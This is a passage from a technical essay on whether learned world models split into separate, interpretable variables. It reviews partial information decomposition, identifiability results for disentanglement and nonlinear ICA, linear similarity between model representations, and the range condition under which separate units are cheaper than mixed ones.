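A reader suggested ignoring synergy and accepting approximate results, but Ruthenis replied that synergy seems too important a feature of reality to ignore. The reader also suggested recording that U⊕V follows from U and V, which would bring the total back to two bits. The choice of which bit to treat as derived would be arbitrary, however, because any of the three follows from the other two.

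### Partial information decomposition

Ruthenis noticed that the extended procedure closely resembles partial information decomposition, a theory introduced by Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*. The theory divides the information that several observations give about a target into redundant, unique and synergistic parts. It only divides up amounts, whereas Ruthenis wants actual variables. For two observations and a target T, the parts must satisfy three equations:

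I(X1,X2;T) = redundant + unique to X1 + unique to X2 + synergistic

I(X1;T) = redundant + unique to X1

I(X2;T) = redundant + unique to X2

If the target T is the complete record (A, B1, B2), the natural decomposition has one redundant bit, A, and one unique bit from each observation. If the observations are U and V and the target is U⊕V, the only information they carry about the target is one synergistic bit.

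Three equations aren't enough to determine the four unknown amounts. *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (2026) points out that with three observations there are 18 amounts and only seven equations. Researchers therefore have to add a definition, usually of redundancy. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the smallest amount of information that any observation gives about each outcome of the target, averaged over the outcomes. This definition compares amounts of information without checking whether the information is the same. If two people each toss a coin and the target is the pair of results, each toss gives one bit about the target, so the definition counts one redundant bit even though the tosses share no information.

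Researchers have proposed many other definitions but have not agreed on one, and a series of proofs explains why. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that no definition can keep all the parts non-negative and also satisfy an "identity" condition, which requires the information two observations share about their own pair to equal the information they have about each other.

*Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) shows that a weaker condition is enough for a contradiction. Take U, V and U⊕V as the observations and all three together as the target. Each observation gives one bit about the target, but the target has only two bits, so if no part is negative, some of the three bits must overlap. Yet any two observations are independent and together determine the whole target. If independent observations share no information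 about their own pair, and relabelling the target makes no difference, then no two of them can overlap.

Their main theorem uses only extensions of ordinary information theory. It states that no decomposition can have all three of these properties:

- No part is negative.
- The amounts don't change when someone relabels the variables.
- Redundancy about a two-part target is the redundancy about the first part plus the redundancy about the second once the first is known.

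Suppose the observations are U and V, and the target consists of U and U⊕V. Starting with U gives zero redundancy, because V carries no information about U, and the observation U adds nothing about U⊕V once U is known. Starting with U⊕V gives one bit, because each observation alone determines U once U⊕V is known. The amount of redundancy therefore depends on the order in which the target's two parts are listed. Any two of the three properties are compatible, so a researcher can choose which one to give up.

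*Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (Lyu, Clark and Raviv, 2026) shows that a better definition would not solve the problem for three or more observations, because the list of parts itself is inadequate. Lyu and colleagues construct two systems in which the target consists of three bits, and each bit can be recovered either from one observation or from the other two together. Both systems therefore have the same list of parts. In the first, the three bits are independent, so the observations give three bits of information about the target. In the second, the third bit is the exclusive or of the first two, so the observations give only two. No formula can calculate the total from the list, because it shows which observations can recover each piece but not how the pieces are related. For three variables without a separate target, Lyu and colleagues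 find a consistent rule. It subtracts one copy of the synergistic amount, which brings the total for U, V and U⊕V back to two bits.

The latest paper, *Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (October 2026), considers a known context that reveals nothing about the target but determines which of two other observations is a copy of it. In each context, one observation is the copy and the other is constant, so a natural rule for handling known observations implies that the two share no information. This conflicts with the requirement that no part of the decomposition be negative, which forces them to share some.

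Ruthenis expects the lack of an agreed measure to matter little in a world that divides neatly into abstractions. This is reasonable for the patches of the photograph, where every bit is either fully shared or private and the obvious count gives a consistent total. But Ruthenis introduced synergy to explain how a mass of atoms can be a dog, and the contradictions arise in cases like this, where variables have to be combined.

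### Speed, temperature and their mixtures

Even without synergy, the procedure may not separate quantities that people regard as distinct, such as the gear's speed and temperature in the example from *Natural Abstractions*. Every patch reveals both quantities, so the procedure puts both into the variable for the set of all patches, and no later step divides that variable. A learner could store either speed and temperature or their sum and difference, and the two descriptions would be equally complete.

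The procedure separates information according to which observations contain it, so it needs observations that contain one quantity without the other. Suppose we add a thermometer that responds only to temperature and a rev counter that responds only to speed. The patches then share only temperature with the thermometer and only speed with the rev counter. The two quantities are now shared by different subsets of the observations, neither of which contains the other, so the procedure produces two variables. If we added only the thermometer, temperature would get its own variable, but the other variable could be speed or any mixture of speed and temperature that completes the description.

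Adding more patches of the same kind would make no difference, because each would reveal both quantities again. Variety in what the observations reveal divides the summary into parts, and a world can be highly redundant without much of that variety.

### When a world model splits into modules

In *From monoliths to modules*, Boyd, Nowak and colleagues (2025) approach the question through a system's dynamics instead of its redundancy. They represent a world model as a transducer, a machine that has a memory and turns a sequence of inputs into a sequence of outputs, possibly with some randomness. Connecting the outputs of small transducers to the inputs of others makes a large one. Boyd and colleagues ask when a large transducer can be split back into smaller ones.

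Their first test applies when only the inputs and outputs can be observed. It measures what they call acausality, which is the information that past outputs give about future inputs to someone who already knows the past inputs, summed over time. Suppose the input is rain and the output is umbrella sales. If past sales helped to predict tomorrow's rain even for someone with a complete record of past rain, no machine fed only with the rain as it fell could have produced those sales. The acausality is zero exactly when such a machine could have produced the outputs. When the memory is also known, a second test checks whether its current state, together with future inputs, captures everything in the past that bears on the future.

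The method looks for the smallest group of signals that could be the output of a machine driven by all the others. It splits off that group as a module and repeats the search on what remains, until it reaches a "prime" group that it can't divide. Several groups may tie for smallest, and the choice among them can lead to different modules.

This notion of a module differs from the one in the argument from economy. Suppose all four bits in the three-observation example are redrawn at every moment. On the first test, any of the three observations could be the output of a machine driven by the other two, so the method could split them off in any order. The modules would be the observations, and A would not get its own, because the method groups whole signals and does not extract a variable that several of them share. For the same reason, it would not separate speed from temperature in a signal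 that carried both.

Boyd and colleagues also prove that joining the smallest exact predictors of the parts gives the smallest exact predictor of the whole. So when a world splits in their sense, a modular model needs no more memory states than any other exact model. This is the best support here for the view that economy and modularity are compatible. It doesn't show that economy produces modularity, because the theorem is about the number of states, not how a system labels them. For example, two modules with two states each have four joint states, and two on-off units can encode these four non-modularly, with one unit tracking the first module and the other depending on both.

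The theory covers only networks without feedback, so it excludes an agent whose actions change what it sees next. The tests also require the probabilities of long histories, which are often impractical to calculate. Boyd and colleagues have not yet tried the method on trained networks.

### A short description or a usable one

The shortest description of the world may not include concepts like gears or dogs. A commenter on *Synthesizing standalone world models part 4* points out that if the basic laws of physics are simple, those laws and the initial conditions are enough to generate the whole history of the universe, and adding higher-level concepts would only make the description longer. The commenter allows that constant random noise might change this, since high-level patterns can survive noise that scrambles the details. But a short program can take too long to run in practice, so a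 learner that needs quick answers has reason to store the speed of a gear even if that makes its description longer.

In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, the measure of a good description gives a reason to divide it into separate parts. *Condensation*, a review of the theory, explains the measure with an information desk. The staff keep notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk must fetch every notebook labelled with any of them. The aim is to keep down the total length of the notebooks fetched, not the length of the whole collection.

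In the three-observation example, let the possible questions be the values of X1, X2 and X3, and give each stored item its own notebook.

| Contents of the notebooks | Total length | Fetched for one question | Fetched for two | Fetched for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2, B3 | 4 bits | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| A⊕B1, B1, B2, B3 | 4 bits | 2 for X1, otherwise 3 | 4 for X2 and X3, otherwise 3 | 4 |
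| X1, X2, X3 | 6 bits | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The first two collections are equally short, but the second is worse to use because a clerk who needs A must also fetch B1. The third is as good as the first for single questions but repeats A when a visitor asks more than one. So this measure favours storing A once, by itself. It doesn't always favour full separation, since notebooks with A, A⊕B1, A⊕B2 and A⊕B3 would score as well as the first collection. It also wouldn't favour separating a gear's speed from its temperature if every question about the gear required both.

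Eisenstat proves that any two collections close to the ideal score must approximately correspond to each other. Reaching the ideal means fetching no more than the joint entropy of the answers, which is not always possible. For example, visitors might ask for the values of U, V and U⊕V. Answering each question with one bit requires three notebooks, so a visitor who asks all three fetches three bits when two would be enough.

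The result also depends on visitors asking several questions together and on a penalty for each notebook fetched. According to the review, these assumptions are hard to justify except by the results they make possible. An ordinary neural network computes all its units for every input, whatever the question, so its prediction error includes no penalty for using an extra unit.

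## How many different encodings would serve equally well?

A learner that has to keep A, B1, B2 and B3 can store A⊕B1 in place of A without using more space. It could also store A⊕B1, B1, A⊕B2 and B3. No unit in this code holds A or B2, but the code still takes four bits and loses no information, because the first two units together give A, and A with the third unit gives B2.

The four source bits have 16 equally likely combinations, and a lossless code on four on-off units gives each combination its own pattern of activity. There are 16! such codes, or about 21 trillion. In all of them, the 16 patterns are equally likely, so the units are independent fair bits. These codes therefore can't be ranked by their length or by the independence of their units.

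| Allowed re-encodings | Number of codes | Codes with a unit for A | Modular codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units and swapping 0 with 1 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| The same, plus combining bits with ⊕ | 322,560 | 86,016 | 384 |
| Any invertible re-encoding | About 21 trillion | About 13 billion | 384 |

About one code in 1,600 has a unit for A (or for 1 − A, which is just as good), and one in 54 billion is modular. Training doesn't pick codes at random and may reach simple ones much more easily, so these fractions aren't the odds that a trained network will end up with such a code. But they show how much the choice of code depends on something other than economy. Wentworth and Lorell's proof that any two natural latents determine each other establishes what the shared information is, but not how a code combines it with everything else.

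### Rotating two continuous variables

The same freedom exists for quantities that vary continuously. Let S be a gear's speed and T its temperature, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and suppose that they are independent and normally distributed. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

U = (S + T)/√2 and V = (T − S)/√2.

S and T can be recovered exactly from U and V, since S = (U − V)/√2 and T = (U + V)/√2. U and V each mix S and T, but they are also independent and normally distributed, with the same spread as S and T. This is because the probability of a pair (S, T) depends only on its distance from the centre, which a rotation doesn't change. The same holds for a rotation by any other angle, so we can't identify the original axes from the distribution of the two variables, however much data we have.

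The normal distribution is a special case. If S and T are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the possible pairs fill a square, and the rotation turns the square into a diamond. U can be close to its maximum only when V is close to zero, so the two are no longer independent. Linear independent component analysis uses this loss of independence to recover sources that are not normally distributed.

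This method fails if the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence doesn't identify the sources in that case. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) gives the assumptions behind this result: the sources are independent, the mixing is smooth and invertible, and the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

The proof uses a construction that *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) traces to Darmois in 1952. Given people's heights and weights, for example, the construction keeps each height and replaces each weight with its percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly at every height, so they are independent of height, and height and percentile together still determine weight. Starting with weight, or with any smooth mixture of height and weight, gives a different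 independent pair. If independence were the only requirement, any observed quantity could count as a source. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) points out that the construction produces independent components even when the true sources are not independent.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a related theorem about disentangled representations, in which a change in one source changes only one coordinate. If there are at least two sources, and their joint probability density is the product of their separate densities, then infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the sources unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every source almost everywhere.

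For evenly spread sources, one such map stretches each source until it is normally distributed, rotates the pair by 45 degrees and then undoes the stretching. If S is at its 90th percentile and T at its 50th, the new coordinates are at about their 82nd and 18th percentiles. Raising T alone to its 90th percentile moves both new coordinates, to about their 97th and 50th percentiles. A world built from the original sources and one built from the new coordinates can produce exactly the same data. A method that uses only the data can't distinguish these worlds, so the representation it learns can't be disentangled with respect to both.

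Locatello and colleagues also tested six methods designed to produce disentangled representations, mostly by encouraging independence between units. They trained more than 12,000 models, running each method on seven sets of images with six strengths of its extra penalty and 50 random starting points. The starting point and penalty strength mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the well-disentangled models without knowing the true sources. This is direct evidence that pressure towards independent units does not reliably produce modular ones.

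Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility of disentanglement in practice. Real data may have structure that a learner with the right built-in preferences can exploit. The theorem means that disentanglement requires both the structure and the preferences.

### What several views of the same thing settle

Both results are about a learner that treats each observation as an undivided whole. Redundancy also lets a learner compare several observations that contain the same information.

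von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, analysed a common training method that uses such comparisons. The network sees two versions of each image, such as a photograph and a recoloured copy. The "content" is whatever sources the two versions share, and the "style" is whatever may differ. An encoder g turns each version into a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with as many numbers as there are content variables. Training minimises

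E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two versions. The first term penalises the encoder for any difference between its two outputs, so it discourages the encoder from using style. The second rewards high entropy, so it encourages the encoder to keep everything the versions share. If the two versions were X1 = (A, B1) and X2 = (A, B2), the first term would exclude B1 and B2, and the second would keep A.

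The theorem is that any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum outputs an invertible function of the content alone. It assumes that the images are a smooth, invertible function of the sources, that every combination of source values is possible, and that every style variable has some chance of changing between versions. It also assumes unlimited data and a known number of content variables. Unlike the older results, it doesn't require any of the sources to be independent.

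This strengthens the argument from redundancy because it shows that a learner can separate what several observations share from what they don't. But the theorem identifies the shared content only as a block, not the individual variables within it. If the content is speed and temperature, an encoder can rotate them by the stretching method described above. Its outputs still match across the two versions and still have maximum entropy, so the training loss is the same.

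In simulations with five content and five style variables, von Kügelgen and colleagues tried to predict the true variables from the encoder's output. They measured success by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. For content, R² was between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four set-ups. For style, it was below 0.1 when all the variables were independent but 0.80 when style depended on content, because information about content then also gives much of the style. In that case, a linear prediction of content reached an R² of 0.98, although the theorem guarantees only an invertible map. So the encoding was much simpler than the theorem requires, at least for this artificial data.

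Tests on computer-generated images agreed less well with the theorem. Rotating a picture by a multiple of 90 degrees doesn't change what object it shows, so the object's class should count as content. After training on such rotations, the representation predicted the background colour almost perfectly (R² 0.99) but the object's class only 33% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven classes. The encoder had captured only part of the information that rotation leaves unchanged. The theorem describes the best possible encoder, which training may not find.

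### From a block to single variables

Different groups of observations often share different sources, and this can break up a block. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023) extended the theory to any number of views, each depending on only some of the sources. They compare these views to an X-ray, an MRI scan and a blood test, which each reveal a different part of a patient's health.

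Their theorem identifies the block of sources shared by any group of views, again up to an invertible map. Three rules then combine the blocks:

- The overlap of two identified blocks is also identifiable.
- What remains of a block after removing the overlap is identifiable if it is independent of the overlap.
- Two blocks together are identifiable if the overlap and the two remainders are all independent of one another.

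Their main example has four views and six sources. Each view leaves out one source. The first omits source 6, the second source 4, the third source 5, and the fourth source 3. All four views therefore share sources 1 and 2, and the first three also share source 3. Removing the block of sources 1 and 2 from the block of sources 1, 2 and 3 isolates source 3, if it is independent of the other two. Sources 1 and 2 always appear together, so no combination of these rules can separate them.

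The same is true of speed and temperature when every view is a patch of the gear. Adding a thermometer isolates temperature, as in Ruthenis's procedure. Here the second rule then also isolates speed, if speed and temperature are independent and vary continuously. They may not be independent in a real gearbox, because friction heats a fast gear, so a rev counter may still be needed.

The requirement that the sources vary continuously also matters. In the four-bit example, removing A from X1 still leaves the choice between B1 and A⊕B1 that Ruthenis's procedure left open. A continuous variable that is independent of A can only be smoothly stretched or reversed, because a new version of it must have the same percentiles at every value of A to remain independent. Yao and colleagues mention discrete variables as one of the gaps between their theory and practice.

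A change in circumstances can rule out alternative encodings, just as an extra view can. Suppose that the speed S has a variance of 4 by day and 1 by night, while the temperature T has a variance of 1 by day and 4 by night. The covariance of the rotated variables U and V is half the variance of T minus half the variance of S. This is −1.5 by day and +1.5 by night, so U and V are no longer independent within either period. Apart from changes of order and scale, S and T are the only pair of linear combinations that are independent in both periods. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* generalises this idea by using an additional observed variable, such as the time or a class label. The method assumes that the sources are independent once this variable's value is known. If their distributions also vary enough with it, the method can undo nonlinear mixing.

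These assumptions make individual sources recoverable in theory, but trained networks can fall well short. Yao and colleagues tested their method on pairs of images that differed in a random subset of the sources, a setting where individual sources are theoretically separable. Their method scored 0.42 on one set of images and 0.30 on another, on a disentanglement measure with a maximum of 1. An earlier method with a similar theoretical guarantee scored 0.11 and 0.09.

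### The cost of reading a scrambled code

So far, every lossless code has counted as equally good, however hard it is to use. The hardest to use is the cryptographic scrambling in *Natural Abstractions*, called a one-way permutation. One candidate replaces each number x with the remainder when 2 to the power x is divided by a prime number. With the prime 11, the numbers from 1 to 10 become 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. With a well-chosen prime a thousand digits long, scrambling x takes a few thousand multiplications, but no published method recovers x in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer.

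The scrambled number has as much mutual information with x as x has with itself. By the standards of the theorems about natural latents, a learner that stores the scrambled number has the same information as a learner that stores x, even though it can't use it. Chan, Lang and Jenner concluded that information theory alone can't express the claim that learners share abstractions, because the intuitive claim is that one learner's abstractions are fairly easy to translate into another's. They mention a possible remedy, a version of information theory that accounts for computational limits.

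The same example suggests a defence of the argument from redundancy. A learner has to use what it stores, and has limited time to do so. Suppose a network holds A⊕B1, B1, A⊕B2 and B3, and one part of it has to predict X3 = (A, B3). That part must first compute A from the first two units. A single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can't do this, since it will be wrong for at least one of the four combinations of A⊕B1 and B1, so the network needs an intermediate step. If the predictions of X1 and X2 also need A, computing it once and keeping the result takes less computation than computing it three times. A network that does this has a unit for A one layer later.

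This reply is convincing when a piece of information is hard to extract and many later computations need it. It rules out the one-way permutation for any learner that has to use x. It is weaker when later computations need something else. For example, a network that only has to report whether the two bits of X1 agree is better off with A⊕B1, which is the answer, and would waste effort computing A. Even where the reply holds, the earlier layer remains as mixed as before.

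Even a network that computes A need not give it a unit of its own. In many networks, a unit outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative. Call the first two units of the scrambled code u and v, each either 0 or 1. Two units of this kind can compute

p = max(0, u + v) and q = max(0, u + v − 1).

Then A = p − 2q. Neither p nor q equals A, but any later unit that uses A can include p − 2q in its own weighted sum. The network does the hard part of computing A once and can reuse the result everywhere, even though A exists only as a direction across two units. Limits on computation favour encodings that make useful information easy to read, and in a neural network a weighted sum is as easy to read as a single unit.

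### When rotation is free

This is why the reply doesn't help against rotations. Suppose the activity of one layer is h and the next layer starts by computing Wh, where W is a table of weights. Replacing h with Rh and W with WR⁻¹, for any invertible linear map R, gives exactly the same result:

(WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh.

The new version needs no extra units or steps. The next layer can read the speed S from S and T with weights of 1 and 0, or from U and V with weights of about 0.71 and −0.71. The squares of the weights add up to 1 in both cases, so a penalty on squared weights, which is common in training, doesn't favour either version. Rotation starts to matter when something acts on each unit separately, such as a rule that its activity can't be negative.

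Language models and many image classifiers end with a linear readout of this kind. The last layer turns an input x into a vector f(x), and each possible output y, such as a word or a class, has its own vector g(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) sets out an established theorem on how much the vectors of two such models can differ if they have the same number of entries and the models give exactly the same probabilities.

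For any fixed output y₀,

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two models agree on all the probabilities, they agree on the left-hand side for every y, so each y gives one linear equation relating the two models' vectors for x. If the vectors have m coordinates and m of the outputs give independent equations, solving them gives f(x) = Mf′(x) for a single invertible matrix M. The condition that ensures enough independent equations is called diversity, and it requires more possible outputs than coordinates. Language models easily meet this requirement. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 possible outputs, while its vectors have on the order of a thousand coordinates.

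Equal predictions thus narrow the set of possible maps between the two representations from all invertible maps to linear ones, even if the networks have different architectures before the last layer. They can't narrow the set further, because any invertible matrix M gives a second model with identical predictions if the output vectors change to match. The theorem covers only the last layer. If a weighted sum of one model's last-layer units gives speed, so does some weighted sum of the other's, but the theorem doesn't help find a single unit for speed.

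### Nearly equal predictions

Two separately trained networks almost never give identical probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved in the 2025 paper that nearly equal predictions don't guarantee even a linear match between representations. For example, one model might place each class of images in its own direction around a circle, with the output vector for that class pointing the same way. A second model might place the same classes in a different order. If the output vectors are long, both models give nearly all the probability to the correct class. They rank the wrong classes differently because the classes have different neighbours, but the probabilities of wrong classes are so small that this barely affects the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of difference between predictions.

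In a numerical version of this construction, lengthening the output vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The similarity score, which is 1 when a linear map turns one representation into the other, stayed at about 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues also found reordered classes in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In one network, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two networks performed almost equally well, but their similarity score was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because the networks had to fit ten classes into two dimensions, which makes the order around the circle unusually important. Their predictions were also not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. In a separate experiment with artificial data, wider networks made more similar predictions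 and had more similar representations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger practical test in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. They trained "teacher" networks to recognise 33 classes of birds and also attributes such as crest colour. They then trained "student" networks to imitate the teachers' class probabilities. Some students minimised the KL divergence between their probabilities and the teachers'. Others matched the teachers' logits, the scores from which a network calculates its probabilities, so unlikely classes counted as much as likely ones.

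| Network | Accuracy on classes | Accuracy of a linear readout of attributes | Linear similarity to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on logits | 0.92 | 0.72 to 0.75 | 0.99 |

The first kind of student classified birds slightly better than the teacher, but a linear readout of its attributes barely beat the 3% accuracy of guessing. The experiment doesn't show whether the attributes were missing or only stored in a form that a linear readout can't use. Either way, classifying birds well did not make the student keep the attributes in the teacher's format.

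The 2026 paper proves that close logits guarantee linear similarity. A small KL divergence also guarantees it if every output has a probability of at least τ, but this guarantee is very weak because the squared distance between the logits can be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 possible outputs, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

Ordinary training minimises a loss equivalent to the KL divergence from the data. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have nevertheless found linear similarity between networks trained this way. They suggest that the early phases of training may be partly responsible, since the closeness of the predictions can't explain the similarity.

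## When does a single unit carry one variable instead of a mixture?

Rotating two variables into each other doesn't put a network at a disadvantage as long as later steps only take weighted sums. This changes when a unit's activity can't be negative. Many artificial networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero in place of any negative number, and brain cells can't fire at a negative rate.

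Suppose one unit carries A and another carries B1, where each source is independently +1 or −1. To keep its activity non-negative, each unit must add a constant of 1, called a bias, which makes the activity 0 or 2. The average squared activity is 2 for each unit and 4 for the pair. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes the units carry (A + B1)/√2 and (A − B1)/√2. Each mixture can fall to −√2, so its unit needs a bias of √2. The average squared activity is then 3 for each unit (a variance of 1 plus a squared bias of 2) and 6 for the pair.

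A penalty on activity therefore favors the network with separate units. Brain cells face such a penalty because firing uses energy, and engineers can add one to an artificial network's training. Neither the penalty nor the ban on negative activity is enough alone. If activity could be negative, no unit would need a bias, and both networks would have a penalty of 2. If there were no penalty, the larger biases wouldn't matter.

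### The price of a mixed unit

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, worked out when separate units are cheaper. They studied a linear autoencoder, a network that turns the sources into unit activities with weighted sums and biases, then rebuilds the sources in the same way. It must rebuild them exactly, has more units than sources, and can't have negative activity. The best network is the one that minimises

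average squared activity + λ × (sum of squared weights),

where λ sets the cost of weights relative to activity.

Take two uncorrelated sources, s₁ and s₂, that each average zero. A mixed unit has activity w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. The alternative is a pair of units with activities w₁s₁ + b₁ and w₂s₂ + b₂. The average squared activities are

mixed: w₁²Var(s₁) + w₂²Var(s₂) + b²

separate: w₁²Var(s₁) + w₂²Var(s₂) + b₁² + b₂².

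The variance terms are the same, so the mixed unit has a lower total penalty than two separate units exactly when b² < b₁² + b₂². Each bias only has to be large enough to prevent negative activity, so the mixed unit's bias depends on the lowest value w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ takes.

Suppose both sources range from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1. The separate units each need a bias of 1, so their squared biases total 2. If the sources sometimes reach −1 together, the mixed unit needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4, so separate units give the smaller total. If the sum of the sources never falls below −1, the mixed unit needs a bias of only 1, whose square is 1, so mixing gives the smaller total.

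The second case is possible even without correlation. Suppose (s₁, s₂) is (−1, 0), (0, −1) or (1, 1) with probability 1/4 each, and (−1, 1) or (1, −1) with probability 1/8 each. Both sources average zero, their correlation is zero, and their sum never falls below −1.

A single mixed unit can't convey two sources, so the proof has to cover the whole network. It starts from a modular network and moves a little of each source's signal into a new mixed unit. This reduces the activity penalty if the mixed unit's squared bias is lower. A very small move barely changes the weight penalty, because that penalty is already at its minimum when the sources have separate units, so λ doesn't affect whether the best network mixes them.

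### The range condition

The full theorem covers any number of sources, with or without correlation. For two sources with averages of zero, lowest values m₁ and m₂, and covariance c, the best network is modular if and only if

(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂c > w₁²m₁² + w₂²m₂²

for every pair of non-zero weights. (If a source's lowest value is further from zero than its highest, the source must first be multiplied by −1.)

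This condition has an equivalent geometric form. The convex hull of the data is the region inside a rubber band stretched around all the plotted points (s₁, s₂). The matrix F has m₁² and m₂² on its diagonal and −c in the other two places, and the points y for which yᵀF⁻¹y = 1 usually form an ellipse. The best network is modular if and only if this ellipse lies within the convex hull.

For uncorrelated sources that range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, which fits inside the full square of possible values. Cutting off a corner of the square doesn't affect the result as long as the cut doesn't reach the circle and the remaining points still have zero means and zero correlation. A diagonal cut that removes every point whose two values sum to less than −√2, or about −1.41, just touches the circle.

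A network whose data includes all the extreme combinations is modular no matter how strongly the sources are correlated. Because the theorem requires exact reconstruction, even a very rare combination counts. Dorrell and colleagues dropped this requirement and tested four corner points, one with a probability of only 0.01. The network was modular when errors were heavily penalized. When the penalty was smaller, it reconstructed the rare point inaccurately and mixed the sources. Without exact reconstruction, an extreme combination therefore favors modularity only if it is common enough to affect the training loss.

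### Cut corners and added correlation

Dorrell and colleagues tested the theorem on two datasets that differed by one point. Removing that point left part of the ellipse outside the convex hull, and the best network switched from units that each carried one variable to units that mixed them. Across many more datasets, the condition correctly predicted which networks would be modular, but a measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not.

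They then trained a nonlinear network with 25 hidden units on 9-by-9-pixel images, each with one lit pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the lit pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"). With ReLUs and penalties on activity and weights, the hidden units split into one group for "what" and another for "where". Without these constraints, the network still solved the task, but its units responded to both.

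The researchers changed the training data in three ways. Removing a single combination from one corner of the grid of "what" and "where" values had no effect, but removing more of that corner produced mixed units. Removing combinations along the diagonals, from the middle outward, did not produce mixed units, even when the gaps reached the single combination at each corner. Duplicating examples along a diagonal correlated "what" with "where", but caused less mixing than cutting a corner did at the same level of mutual information. An autoencoder with three sources and a network trained on realistic computer-generated images showed the same pattern.

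These experiments support the role of range in nonlinear networks, where the theorem doesn't apply. But the "what" and "where" network had to output the two sources separately, so the task already defined them as the relevant variables.

The theory may also explain why two experiments on grid cells, brain cells that fire at regularly spaced positions in an animal's surroundings, got different results. In 2019, Butler and colleagues found that these cells carried only position when rewards were sometimes in random places and sometimes in fixed ones. Boccara and colleagues, who kept the possible reward sites fixed all day, found cells that mixed position with reward. Position and reward were statistically dependent in both experiments, but the second made some combinations of them impossible. In simulations by Dorrell and colleagues, networks mixed the two only when every room had fixed reward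 sites.

### What redundancy does to the condition

Statistical dependence between sources does not alone determine whether a network is modular. For example, friction makes a gear's speed and temperature correlated. If the data still includes fast, cold gears and slow, hot ones, the range condition favours separate units. If fast gears are never cold, one corner of the joint range is missing, and mixing the two variables may be more efficient. The correlation then strengthens the effect of the missing corner.

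The inequality also applies to sources that are nearly copies of each other. Suppose each is spread evenly between −1 and 1, but they never differ by more than 0.1. With weights of 1 and −1, the left side of the inequality is at most 0.01 − 0.65, while the right side is 2, so the condition fails and the best network mixes the sources. A unit that encodes their difference needs almost no bias and is hardly ever active, so including one saves energy.

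Two sources that are nearly copies of each other can still have a modular representation if they sometimes disagree completely. Two sources that are each +1 or −1 and agree 99% of the time have a covariance of 0.98. With the same weights, the left side is 4 − 1.96 = 2.04, just above the 2 on the right. This margin approaches zero as disagreements become rarer, and a network that tolerates small errors may fail to represent the disagreements.

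So far, the network has received the sources directly, but the argument from redundancy is about learners that see only observations. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) extends the theorem to networks that receive linear mixtures of the sources and have to rebuild those mixtures. If two sources affect the observations in similar ways, the penalty on weights favors encoding them similarly. This can make the network mix sources that it would otherwise separate, or do the reverse when it counteracts the effect of a missing corner.

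For example, let speed S and temperature T be independent, each +1 or −1, and let four instruments read S, T, S + T and S + T. Speed affects the readings in the pattern (1, 0, 1, 1) and temperature in the pattern (0, 1, 1, 1). The cosine of the angle between these patterns, which measures their overlap, is 2/3. For two sources like these, the condition in the 2026 paper works out to

2ρ(1 + λ/(1 − ρ²)) < 1,

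where ρ is the overlap and each pattern has been scaled to length 1. The best network can therefore be modular only if the overlap is below one half. In this case it mixes speed with temperature, even though they are independent and all four combinations occur.

The effect of redundancy on this network depends on which quantity the observations repeat. Adding more instruments that read S + T makes the sum more redundant and increases the overlap, which favours mixing more strongly. Adding two more instruments that read S alone and two more that read T alone reduces the overlap to 2/5, and the best network is then modular if λ is small enough.

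The 2026 paper also shows that if the activities of a given network's units are "different enough", in a sense similar to the range condition, then every rotation other than a reordering of the units makes some activity negative. Two equally good networks with the same pattern of similarities between inputs must then contain the same units. But this doesn't guarantee that each unit carries a single source.

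### Superposition

The range condition applies to networks with units to spare. Networks may also mix features because they have too few units to give each feature its own. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

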